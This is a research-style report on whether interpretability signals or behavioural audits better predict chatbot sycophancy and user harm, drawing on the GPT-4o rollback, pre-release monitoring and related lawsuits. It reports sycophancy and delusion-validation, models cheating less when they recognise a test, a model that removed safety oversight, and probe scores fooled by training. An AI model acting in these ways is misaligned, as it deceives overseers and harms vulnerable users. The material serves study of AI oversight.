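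Two models can share a latent that is active when users are distressed, but it may affect their replies differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each. If a label described when a latent was active in one model, it usually did so in the others too. The correlation between models was 0.93 for how clearly the label fitted, but only 0.37 for how well it predicted the latent's effect on the model's output.

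### Differences in scale, training and product

There is little evidence on whether findings from small models hold in larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that steering vectors from Llama models with one and three billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the version with eight billion. But those models belong to one family, and the differences in size between them are probably small compared with the gap between them and a leading commercial model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a direction that tracked the model's preferences could steer Gemma-3-27B, but the same methods did not work on Qwen-3.5-122B. The larger model also has a different architecture, so size may not be the reason. Baez and colleagues found that factual and opinion sycophancy were closely aligned in Gemma but not in Llama,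 and size can't be the main reason because the Gemma model had 12 billion parameters and the Llama model had 8 billion.

The results also depend on the kind of feature. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors between models. Vectors that make a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions did worse.

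Training can also change different models in different ways. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's answers change when a prompt tells it to answer as a certain kind of person. They tested seven pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after further training. They then used the pattern of how training changed these effects in one pair to predict the changes in another, adjusting only the pattern's overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, this did worse than assuming that training had multiplied every effect by the same amount. A second adjustment removed this disadvantage but gave no significant improvement over that assumption.

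A closed chatbot also differs from an open-weight model in ways outsiders often can't see, such as its system prompt and memory. In six of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, a pattern measured with one wording predicted answers to a new wording less well than a newly measured one, even though the model had not changed. Kirgis and colleagues also got different results from ChatGPT's website and its API.

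Finding the same cause in several open models is some evidence that a closed chatbot shares it, but weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Developers release them for commercial or scientific reasons, and a closed chatbot may differ from all of them in the same way.

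### A prediction that could fail

Researchers could make a much stronger case for a proxy by using its internals to predict something new about the closed chatbot. The test would have five steps:

1. Find an internal feature that makes the proxy validate false beliefs, using steering with random directions as a control, and work out which messages activate it.
2. Write kinds of chat that separate this feature from its usual companions, and forecast how often the closed chatbot will validate the user's belief in each.
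3. Ask other researchers, who have seen both models' audit results but no activations, to forecast the same rates.
4. Register both forecasts, the chats and the scoring rule before running anything on the closed chatbot.
5. Run the chats in the product people actually use, and record its version and the date.

Each forecast's score is its average squared error. In these invented results for the earlier example, the closed chatbot validated the user in half of the audit chats where the user was both certain and flattering. The researchers without activations can't tell which of the two features mattered, so they forecast a 25% validation rate for each alone. The proxy's internals suggest that certainty causes nearly all of the validation.

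| New chats | Forecast from internals | Forecast from behaviour | Result if the proxy is good | Result if the proxy is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain only | 45% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Flattering only | 5% | 25% | 10% | 40% |

The internal forecast's error is 0.0025 if the proxy is good and 0.1225 if it is bad. The behavioural forecast's error is 0.0225 in both cases. With 200 chats of each kind, chance would rarely move a rate by more than about 7 percentage points, so the two outcomes would be easy to tell apart.

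Both teams must be allowed to use the closed chatbot's audit results to set the general level of their forecasts. Otherwise the internal forecast could do better just because its team had adjusted it to the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues designed their comparison to expose this problem.

A stronger baseline would be the proxy's own replies to the new chats. If those replies predict the closed chatbot's behavior as well as the activations do, the activations only helped in deciding which chats to write. That could still be valuable, particularly if nobody would have thought of those chats otherwise.

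Chlenski and colleagues tested something close to this stronger alternative when they used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage would most influence GPT-4o. In the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap and 29% for guessing. In the other cases, it was right only 47% of the time. The predictions used Qwen's answers, not its activations, so they support using open models as proxies but don't show that looking inside them helps.

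If the internal forecast were more accurate, that would be good evidence that the same features of a message matter to both models. The result would not show that the closed chatbot has the same direction in its activations. Researchers would also have to repeat the test when the company changed the model.

### Questions that need no internal match

Some questions about harm don't depend on whether the proxy and the closed chatbot work alike inside.

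| Question | What has to match |
|---|---|
| How do people respond to a given dose of warmth? | The replies, the users and how they use the chatbot |
| Can a model praise users without agreeing with them? | Nothing, since one example shows that it is possible |
| How often does the closed chatbot confirm delusions? | Nothing, since researchers can test it directly |
| Why does it confirm them? | The internal reason |
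| Would subtracting this direction stop it? | The reason and the direction |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is an example of the first kind. Its results could apply to a closed chatbot that writes like the steered Llama, even if it does so for a completely different reason. Researchers would need to compare more than the warmth of the replies, though, because a commercial chatbot with the same warmth score might flatter its users much less.

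## Predicting harm in a new version before release

Companies can study their own chatbots without a proxy, by reading a new version's activations before release and comparing them with those of the version it will replace. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days, is a good case for judging what this would add, because the company explained in some detail which checks it had run.

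### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes higher-scoring replies more probable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed its focus on short-term feedback.

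| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so users were likely to approve of its replies whether or not those replies served them well.

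The users liked the update but the testers were uneasy about it, and OpenAI chose to release it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it was clear that the model was flattering people and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

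### Whether a sycophancy audit would have been enough

An audit would probably have caught the problem with this update without any evidence from inside the model. Ordinary use revealed the change within two days, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company also had research projects on related behaviours, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release checks.

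The audit need not have been large. Suppose the old version sided with mistaken users in 40% of 400 scripted chats and the new one in 55%. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Some of the chats should have included saved memories, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

A high reading on an internal measure of sycophancy might not have changed the decision, though. OpenAI already had a warning from its testers and overruled it because users liked the new version. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

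Internal evidence might have been more useful for choosing the training data and reward signals, before there was a finished version to audit.

### Forecasting from the training data

Anthropic's persona vectors are directions for character traits, and the company has used them to forecast what a set of training data will do to a model. The method has four steps:

1. Describe a trait, such as sycophancy, and have a language model write prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite.
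2. Take the difference-in-means between the two kinds of reply, which is the persona vector.
3. Measure how much further each training reply points along the vector than the reply the model would have written by itself.
4. Average these differences over the data. A high average predicts that training on the data will strengthen the trait.

In the earlier two-number example, the direction for agreeing with a false belief was (2, 1). If a training reply has activations of (3, 2) and the model's own reply would have had (1, 1), their scores are 8 and 3. The difference of 5 means training on this reply would pull the model towards agreement.

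Anthropic tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training on the samples that scored highest for sycophancy made a model more sycophantic than training on random samples did, and the lowest-scoring samples generally had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the openly sycophantic samples. Some of the high-scoring samples were requests for romantic or sexual role play, which a person checking for flattery could easily have missed.

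It is less clear that the method would have caught the GPT-4o update. Anthropic fine-tuned its models on fixed sets of replies, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new replies as training goes on. OpenAI could still have compared replies that earned a thumbs-up with those that earned a thumbs-down. If the approved replies lay further along the sycophancy vector, OpenAI would have had a reason to distrust the new reward signal. But a judge that only read the replies for flattery might have found the same difference.

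An independent comparison by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, gives some idea of the error rates. They checked four open models repeatedly while training them on data that might make them misbehave. They called a saved copy of a model dangerous if more than 6% of its replies to a standard set of questions were misaligned. A monitor using a persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of the dangerous copies but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. A monitor using seven directions, including sycophancy, honesty and harmlessness, missed 1.8% of the dangerous copies and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

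### The misaligned persona latent

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI found the latent in GPT-4o whose activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tests whether it could serve as an early warning.

The researchers recorded the average activation of 2.1 million latents on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, was usually active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Its rise perfectly separated the fine-tuned models that misbehaved from those that did not. Some of this success comes from selection, because the researchers had used some of the same models to choose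 the latent. But its rise also identified models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the researchers had not used those models in the ranking.

To test for early warning, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data.

| | Insecure code | Subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad data at which the latent had risen substantially | 5% | 5% |
| Share at which mild misalignment appeared | 75% | 25% |
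| Misaligned replies when all the data was bad | 17.7% | 61.5% |

The latent therefore rose at a much lower share of bad data than the behavioural score did. Each mixture produced a separate finished model, so this does not show that the latent rises earlier in time. The models with 5% bad data showed essentially no misalignment on the 44 prompts, so a warning based on the latent before release would be a false alarm unless the model misbehaved in some way that the prompts did not cover.

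In one case, the latent gave a useful reason to test a model further. Wang and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks and another on honest solutions. The cheating version scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the latent was more active in it than in the honest version. The evidence that anything was wrong came from wider behavioural testing. The cheating version gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have in 17.8% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the honest version, and removed safety oversight in 45.7% of scenarios, compared with 22.9%.

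A developer worried about an unknown problem would not have test prompts for it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone could read descriptions of 100 latents and notice a theme. If OpenAI had done this with the April update, a latent for flattery might have appeared on the list. Wang and colleagues caution, though, that the misbehaviour they studied was already known and easy to detect, and that they compared models before and after brief, narrow training. A commercial update changes much more at once than that training did.

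### Whether internal warnings come early

An internal signal can give early warning during training only if it changes before the replies do. Nghiem and colleagues tested this in 24 training runs that eventually crossed their 6% threshold. The monitor flagged the model before the crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four, so it mostly detected misbehaviour that had already begun. It needs only the activations on 115 prompts, with no replies to generate or judge, so a developer could use it throughout training and run a full audit whenever it flagged something.

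The monitor responded to the content of the training data. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports, both sets of answers changed the activations considerably, but the monitor predicted more misbehaviour after the dangerous ones. The same type of monitor did much worse on an unfamiliar, larger Qwen model, where it missed every dangerous copy. After the researchers refitted it using that model's own training runs, it missed 16.4% of them. It also failed on models that were misaligned from the start, which is a serious limitation for a company whose current chatbot may have the problem it is looking for.

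Other internal signals have been less reliable. Earlier research had linked the onset of misbehaviour to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They saw such a turn in the first phase but not the later ones, and it did not consistently track the model's behaviour. They also found that the model's apparently rapid recovery on good advice largely disappeared once the good and bad answers were about the same length.

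### Forecasting from behaviour

Some forecasts need no activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to be sycophantic or to give unsafe advice on one subject, then measured the same behaviour on other subjects. With p₁ for the rate on the training subject and p₂ for the rate on another, the results were close to:

Φ⁻¹(p₂) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁)

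The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so a model that was sycophantic in 30% of its replies about law would be sycophantic in about 30% of those about medicine. When fitted to four of the models and used to predict the fifth, the line typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice. A small audit on one subject may therefore be a good predictor of a model's sycophancy on others, at least when training has directly strengthened that sycophancy.

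Predicting which other traits will change is harder. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time and measured the effects on the rest. Some side effects were surprising. For instance, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

| Way of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning | Rank correlation with the actual effects |
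|---|---|
| Fine-tune other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Ask for the trait in the system prompt | 0.58 |
| Have Claude Opus 5.5 forecast them | About 0.35 |

An internal method would have to improve on these figures to be worth the effort. It would be especially hard to justify over a system prompt, which a developer can try in an afternoon without training anything.

### Pre-release audits in 2026

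Companies now test for several of the behaviours that OpenAI missed, and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card includes two new sets of tests, for emotional reliance and mental health. They measure how often replies avoid content that OpenAI's policies disallow. These tests can miss sycophancy, since a chatbot can flatter someone into a bad decision without breaking a content policy.

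Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reporting both matters because a company that measured only sycophancy could improve its score by making the chatbot harsh. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark that scores kinds of misbehaviour separately, found that low overall rates can also hide large shifts in individual behaviours.

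New versions don't always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic dealt with most of that problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and safety instructions in the system prompt also improved the replies of the next version, Mythos 5.1. An audit or a reading of the model's internals should therefore use the system prompt of the product whose behavior it is meant to predict.

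For delusions, a company could replay real conversations to a new version before release, as in DelusionEval, which clearly separated GPT-5.4 from GPT-4o.

### When a model recognises a test

An audit predicts a chatbot's behaviour in ordinary use only if the chatbot behaves the same way during the audit. Suppose a chatbot validates a false belief in 20% of ordinary chats, but in only 2% of the chats it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of an audit's chats as tests, the audit will find a rate of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8%. If the next version recognises 80% of them and is otherwise identical, the rate will fall to 5.6%. The company would report that it had more than halved the problem, even though the rate in ordinary chats was still 20%.

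Some current models behave differently when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and cheating on code is very different from flattering a lonely user. Still, auditors could run the same experiment on sycophancy by adding or removing signs that a conversation is a test.

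Testers can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it was being tested, and the company expected that it recognised the tests at other times without saying so. Evidence from inside the model could help here, because replies alone can't reveal recognition that the model neither mentions nor obviously acts on.

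Anthropic now checks a model's activations for awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readings connect that awareness to what the model did. A score of 6 or more means the readings link it to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for it.

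A developer could estimate how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by subtracting a direction for test recognition from its activations and repeating the audit, with random directions as a control. If sycophancy rose only when the developer subtracted the recognition direction, the original audit probably underestimated it. An internal measure of sycophancy needs the same check, because recognising a test may change the model's activations as well as its replies.

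OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and this applies to all such tests.

### Whether an internal score adds to the audit

All these forecasts were of models' behaviour, not of harm to users. A company can measure behaviour directly before release, so an internal score is worth using as a surrogate measure of harm only if it adds to what can already be predicted from the audit.

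Let Y be the harm measured among users of a version, A its audit score, I its internal score and e the error. Researchers would fit two equations to a set of past versions:

Y = a + bA + e

Y = a + bA + cI + e

If c is reliably different from zero, the internal score contains information about harm that the audit lacks. A stricter test is whether the second equation predicts harm better in versions the researchers did not use to fit it. A strong correlation between the internal score and harm is not enough, as these invented figures show.

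| Version | Audit score | Internal score | Harm in example 1 | Harm in example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 16 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In example 1, harm is always half the audit score, so b = 0.5, c = 0 and the internal score adds nothing to the prediction, even though its correlation with harm is 0.8. In example 2, harm is always twice the internal score, so b = 0, c = 2 and the company should prefer the internal score to the audit.

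Real data would be much noisier, and four versions would be far too few. Let r be the correlation between the internal score and harm after removing what the audit explains about each. The number of versions needed for 80% power is approximately:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]² + 4

The number of versions needed, n, is 30 if r is 0.5, which would be a large improvement, and 86 if r is 0.3. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so 30 versions would take around six years at that pace. The company would also have to measure harm among the users of each version. The earlier calculation for rare, serious harms required 235,000 people per version, so 30 versions would require about seven million.

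Pooling versions from several companies would be faster, but the same internal score can mean different things in different models. In research by Nghiem and colleagues, typical activation size varied about 80-fold across the four models. Even after they adjusted for this, their monitor needed refitting for a new model.

A more practical plan is to train 30 versions of one open model on different data and randomly assign people to them. With 400 people per version, the trial would need 12,000 participants and could measure milder outcomes, such as willingness to apologise after an argument. The versions should differ in several behaviours, not just sycophancy. Otherwise the audit and the internal score would rise and fall together, and the regression could not separate them.

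The internal score should also do more than reproduce the audit's results. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor to a behavioural score, so it can stand in for the behavioural test and is easier to run, but there is little reason to expect it to predict harm that the test misses. Researchers might do better with a score for something the audit measures badly, such as whether the model recognises a test without saying so.

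### Training against the score

Even a score that passed this test could stop working once developers trained the model to lower it. Suppose again that the probe's score is 2 × the first number plus the second, but only the first number affects the reply. A chatbot about to confirm the man's hidden code has activations of (3, 2), which score 8, above the probe's cut-off of 5.5. Training to lower the score could make the first number smaller, as the developer intends, or it could change the activations to (3, −2), which score 4. In the second case, the probe would predict a correction, but the chatbot would still confirm the code because the first number hasn't changed.

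Anthropic's method of adding a persona vector during training supplies the shift towards a trait, so the model doesn't have to learn it. A low reading along the same vector is therefore expected after training, which makes it weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would otherwise be. The developer needs to check the replies or use a measure that wasn't part of the training.

Choosing between finished versions can also make a score less reliable, though more slowly. Suppose a company has 20 equally harmful candidates whose internal scores differ only by chance. If it releases the one with the lowest score, that score will on average be almost two standard deviations below the typical candidate's, with no benefit to users. The company can limit this by keeping one audit and one internal score out of both training and selection, and using them only for the final decision. OpenAI lacked this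 separation in April 2025, when it used thumbs-up ratings to help train the update and then to help approve it.

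## What evidence regulation and redesign need

OpenAI decided for itself which checks the April 2025 update had to pass. Legislators and courts have since begun to make some of these decisions. Most of the evidence they require concerns a company's safeguards, its public statements and its users' injuries, and very little of it has to come from inside the model.

### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

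The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. To offer one, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users in crisis to a helpline. The company must publish details of the protocol and tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

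An investigator could check most of this with a test account and the company's website. The rules for minors are harder to enforce because they depend on what the company knew about a user's age, and the evidence for that is in the company's records.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many crises occurred. An app that issued 10,000 referrals might have responded to nearly every crisis, if there were 10,500, or to only one in five, if there were 50,000. The statute limits the report to the referral count and descriptions of the company's protocols, so it won't include an estimate of missed crises.

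People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. They would have to connect the injury to the violation, for example by showing that the app never displayed a helpline.

New York's law is similar but leaves enforcement to the state. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. Another section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), requires a notice, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law took effect on 5 November 2025 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A company can make reasonable efforts and still miss some crises, so the most relevant evidence would be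 how often its detector fails and what the company did when it learned of the failures.

Neither law has a rule on sycophancy or the validation of delusions. In New York, the man with the headlines would have received regular reminders that he was talking to a machine, but he probably knew that already. A separate New York State Senate bill addresses design by prohibiting AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Under such a rule, an investigator would have to show that the feature was present, and whoever wrote the list of unsafe features would need evidence that those features cause harm.

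### The EU AI Act and the FTC inquiry

The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if a technique has the objective or the effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

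A regulator therefore needs evidence about both conduct and outcomes. The manipulative farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied would probably fall short on outcomes, because they kept people in the chat only a minute or so longer. With sycophancy, a company can also argue that its chatbot learned to flatter people by accident, so the technique was not purposeful. Evidence from inside the model could show that it computes something about the user's weakness before flattering them, but it is unclear whether a court would regard that as a purpose.

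The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, they must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. The European Commission can evaluate such a model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. This is the clearest route to internal evidence in any of these laws, but only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use it.

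In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. One of its commissioners, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Passes Novel Law Requiring Safeguards for AI Companions*. The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm before and after release, approve characters, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry sets no standard of proof. Full answers could still be valuable because they would cover experiments and complaints that outsiders have never seen.

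| Rule or inquiry | What it turns on | Useful evidence | Role of internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Conduct, plus injury in private lawsuits | Test accounts, published protocols, proof of injury | None required |
| New York's companion law | Conduct | Test accounts, records of how well detection works | None required |
| EU ban on manipulation | Conduct and outcomes | Audits, experiments with users, proof of likely harm | None required |
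| EU rules for the most capable models | Testing and risk management | Evaluations, documentation, incident reports | The Commission can request access |
| FTC inquiry | Design, testing and business practices | Companies' answers and records | Depends on what the companies have studied |

### What plaintiffs have to prove

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The law firms that brought the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, describe it as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026,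 so no jury will decide whether the design caused the death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Adam Raine died in April 2025, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy, and in their complaint they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Fortune, 2025). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others for joint management before trial. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law.

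If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, California law gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design contributed to the harm, in which case OpenAI would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Whether a safer design was feasible also matters under the second test. Plaintiffs could try to prove feasibility with an internal repair such as activation capping, but an earlier version that flattered people less would be much easier to explain to a jury.

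Users can see most of the alleged defects. In their request to the Superior Court of California, plaintiffs in the first eight cases listed humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to keep chatting, constant availability and a memory that stored intimate details. Transcripts and product tests can establish most of these without reading the model's activations.

Causation is harder to prove. Plaintiffs have to show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that Adam had shown risk factors for several years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The risk factors make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but they also suggest he was more vulnerable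 to a bad reply. The number of referrals means little unless we also know what the chatbot wrote around them.

Outcome studies could help by showing how much a design raises the risk. If RR is the risk with the design divided by the risk without it, the share of cases among exposed users that would not have happened without the design is roughly:

(RR − 1) / RR

If the design triples the risk, it caused two thirds of the harms among users exposed to it. A court that knew nothing else about a user could then conclude that the design more likely than not caused that user's harm. If the risk ratio is 1.5, the share is one third. These figures assume that the comparison of risks is fair and that the design protects nobody. No study has measured this ratio for suicide or psychosis, and a person's history could make the probability much higher or lower.

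Activations would add little on this point, since they affected Adam only through the text he read. Plaintiffs might still want to use them to show why the chatbot wrote that text. OpenAI could recompute the activations from an old conversation, but only if it had kept the weights of the model version that produced it, the system prompt and the stored memories from the time. A request to preserve evidence should therefore cover all of these, even if nobody yet plans to analyse them.

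### The records each side wants

Lawyers in the first eight cases expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to obtain terabytes of documents and electronic records. The amended Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. Records relevant to that claim would include test results, warnings from staff and the reasons for overruling them.

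OpenAI wants evidence about the user's life, and asked the Raine family for all documents relating to memorial services, including photographs and eulogies, according to Dataconomy's *The OpenAI lawsuit over a teen's death just took a darker turn* (2025). The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". A court that has to decide what ChatGPT contributed will need some evidence about other causes, but it is hard to see what a eulogy would add to medical records and the chats.

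Courts can also order evidence on a scale that researchers have never had. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that a judge made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs. A similar sample in a case about delusions would show how often ChatGPT validates them across ordinary users. Research on the logs of people who came to harm lacks that comparison. The sample would not show what happened to those users afterwards.

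In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. To prove deception, a state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with how the product behaved and what the company knew. An internal measurement could matter a great deal to that last point. If staff had seen a latent for sycophancy rise before a release, the reading would be evidence that the company had been warned, even if no one could show that the latent caused any harm.

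Some remedies don't require knowing why a model replied as it did. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended after his ex-girlfriend alleged that the chatbot was fuelling his delusions about her. The judge issued the temporary order at an emergency hearing (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

### Whether outsiders need access to internals

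One view is that regulators can treat chatbots like other consumer products. A crash test shows whether a car protects its passengers, and a trial shows whether a drug works, often before anyone knows the mechanism. Behavioural audits and outcome studies can likewise show whether a chatbot harms its users before anyone knows why. They can cover the whole product, including its notifications and crisis messages, which an analysis of the model's activations would miss. They also measure something closer to the harm, and nobody has yet shown that a score computed from activations predicts harm to users better than an audit does.

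Supporters of this view still have reason to want better access than outsiders have today. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures that don't require access to a model's weights: standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send the reports to every affected company.

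Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, arguing that audits of text alone miss too much. Auditors with access to a model's weights can search for inputs that cause failures by using its gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. Auditors who can only send messages have to guess which ones to try. Access to the weights also lets auditors fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour and study its parts separately.

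The comparison with cars is weakest here, because a car meets a fairly limited range of crashes, while a chatbot can receive almost any message. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Stronger attacks, however, expose failures that ordinary users may never meet. For example, an auditor who discovers that a strange string of characters makes a chatbot validate delusions has learned very little about the risk to someone who writes in ordinary sentences.

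Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company trained, tested and deployed the model. For harms to users, this information is probably more useful than access to the weights. The main lessons from the GPT-4o rollback came from OpenAI's account of its reward signals, A/B tests and release decision. An auditor with full access to the activations but none of those records could have found the sycophancy without learning why OpenAI released the model.

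Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since stolen weights can't be recalled and chat logs contain private information. Auditors can address much of this concern by running their analyses on the company's computers instead of taking a copy of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, so a regulator could choose the level that suits the question. The proposal is about dangerous capabilities, but the same approach suits chatbot harms. Most audits could begin with the finished product and the company's records, then examine the model's activations if a serious failure remained unexplained.

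### Turning claims into questions

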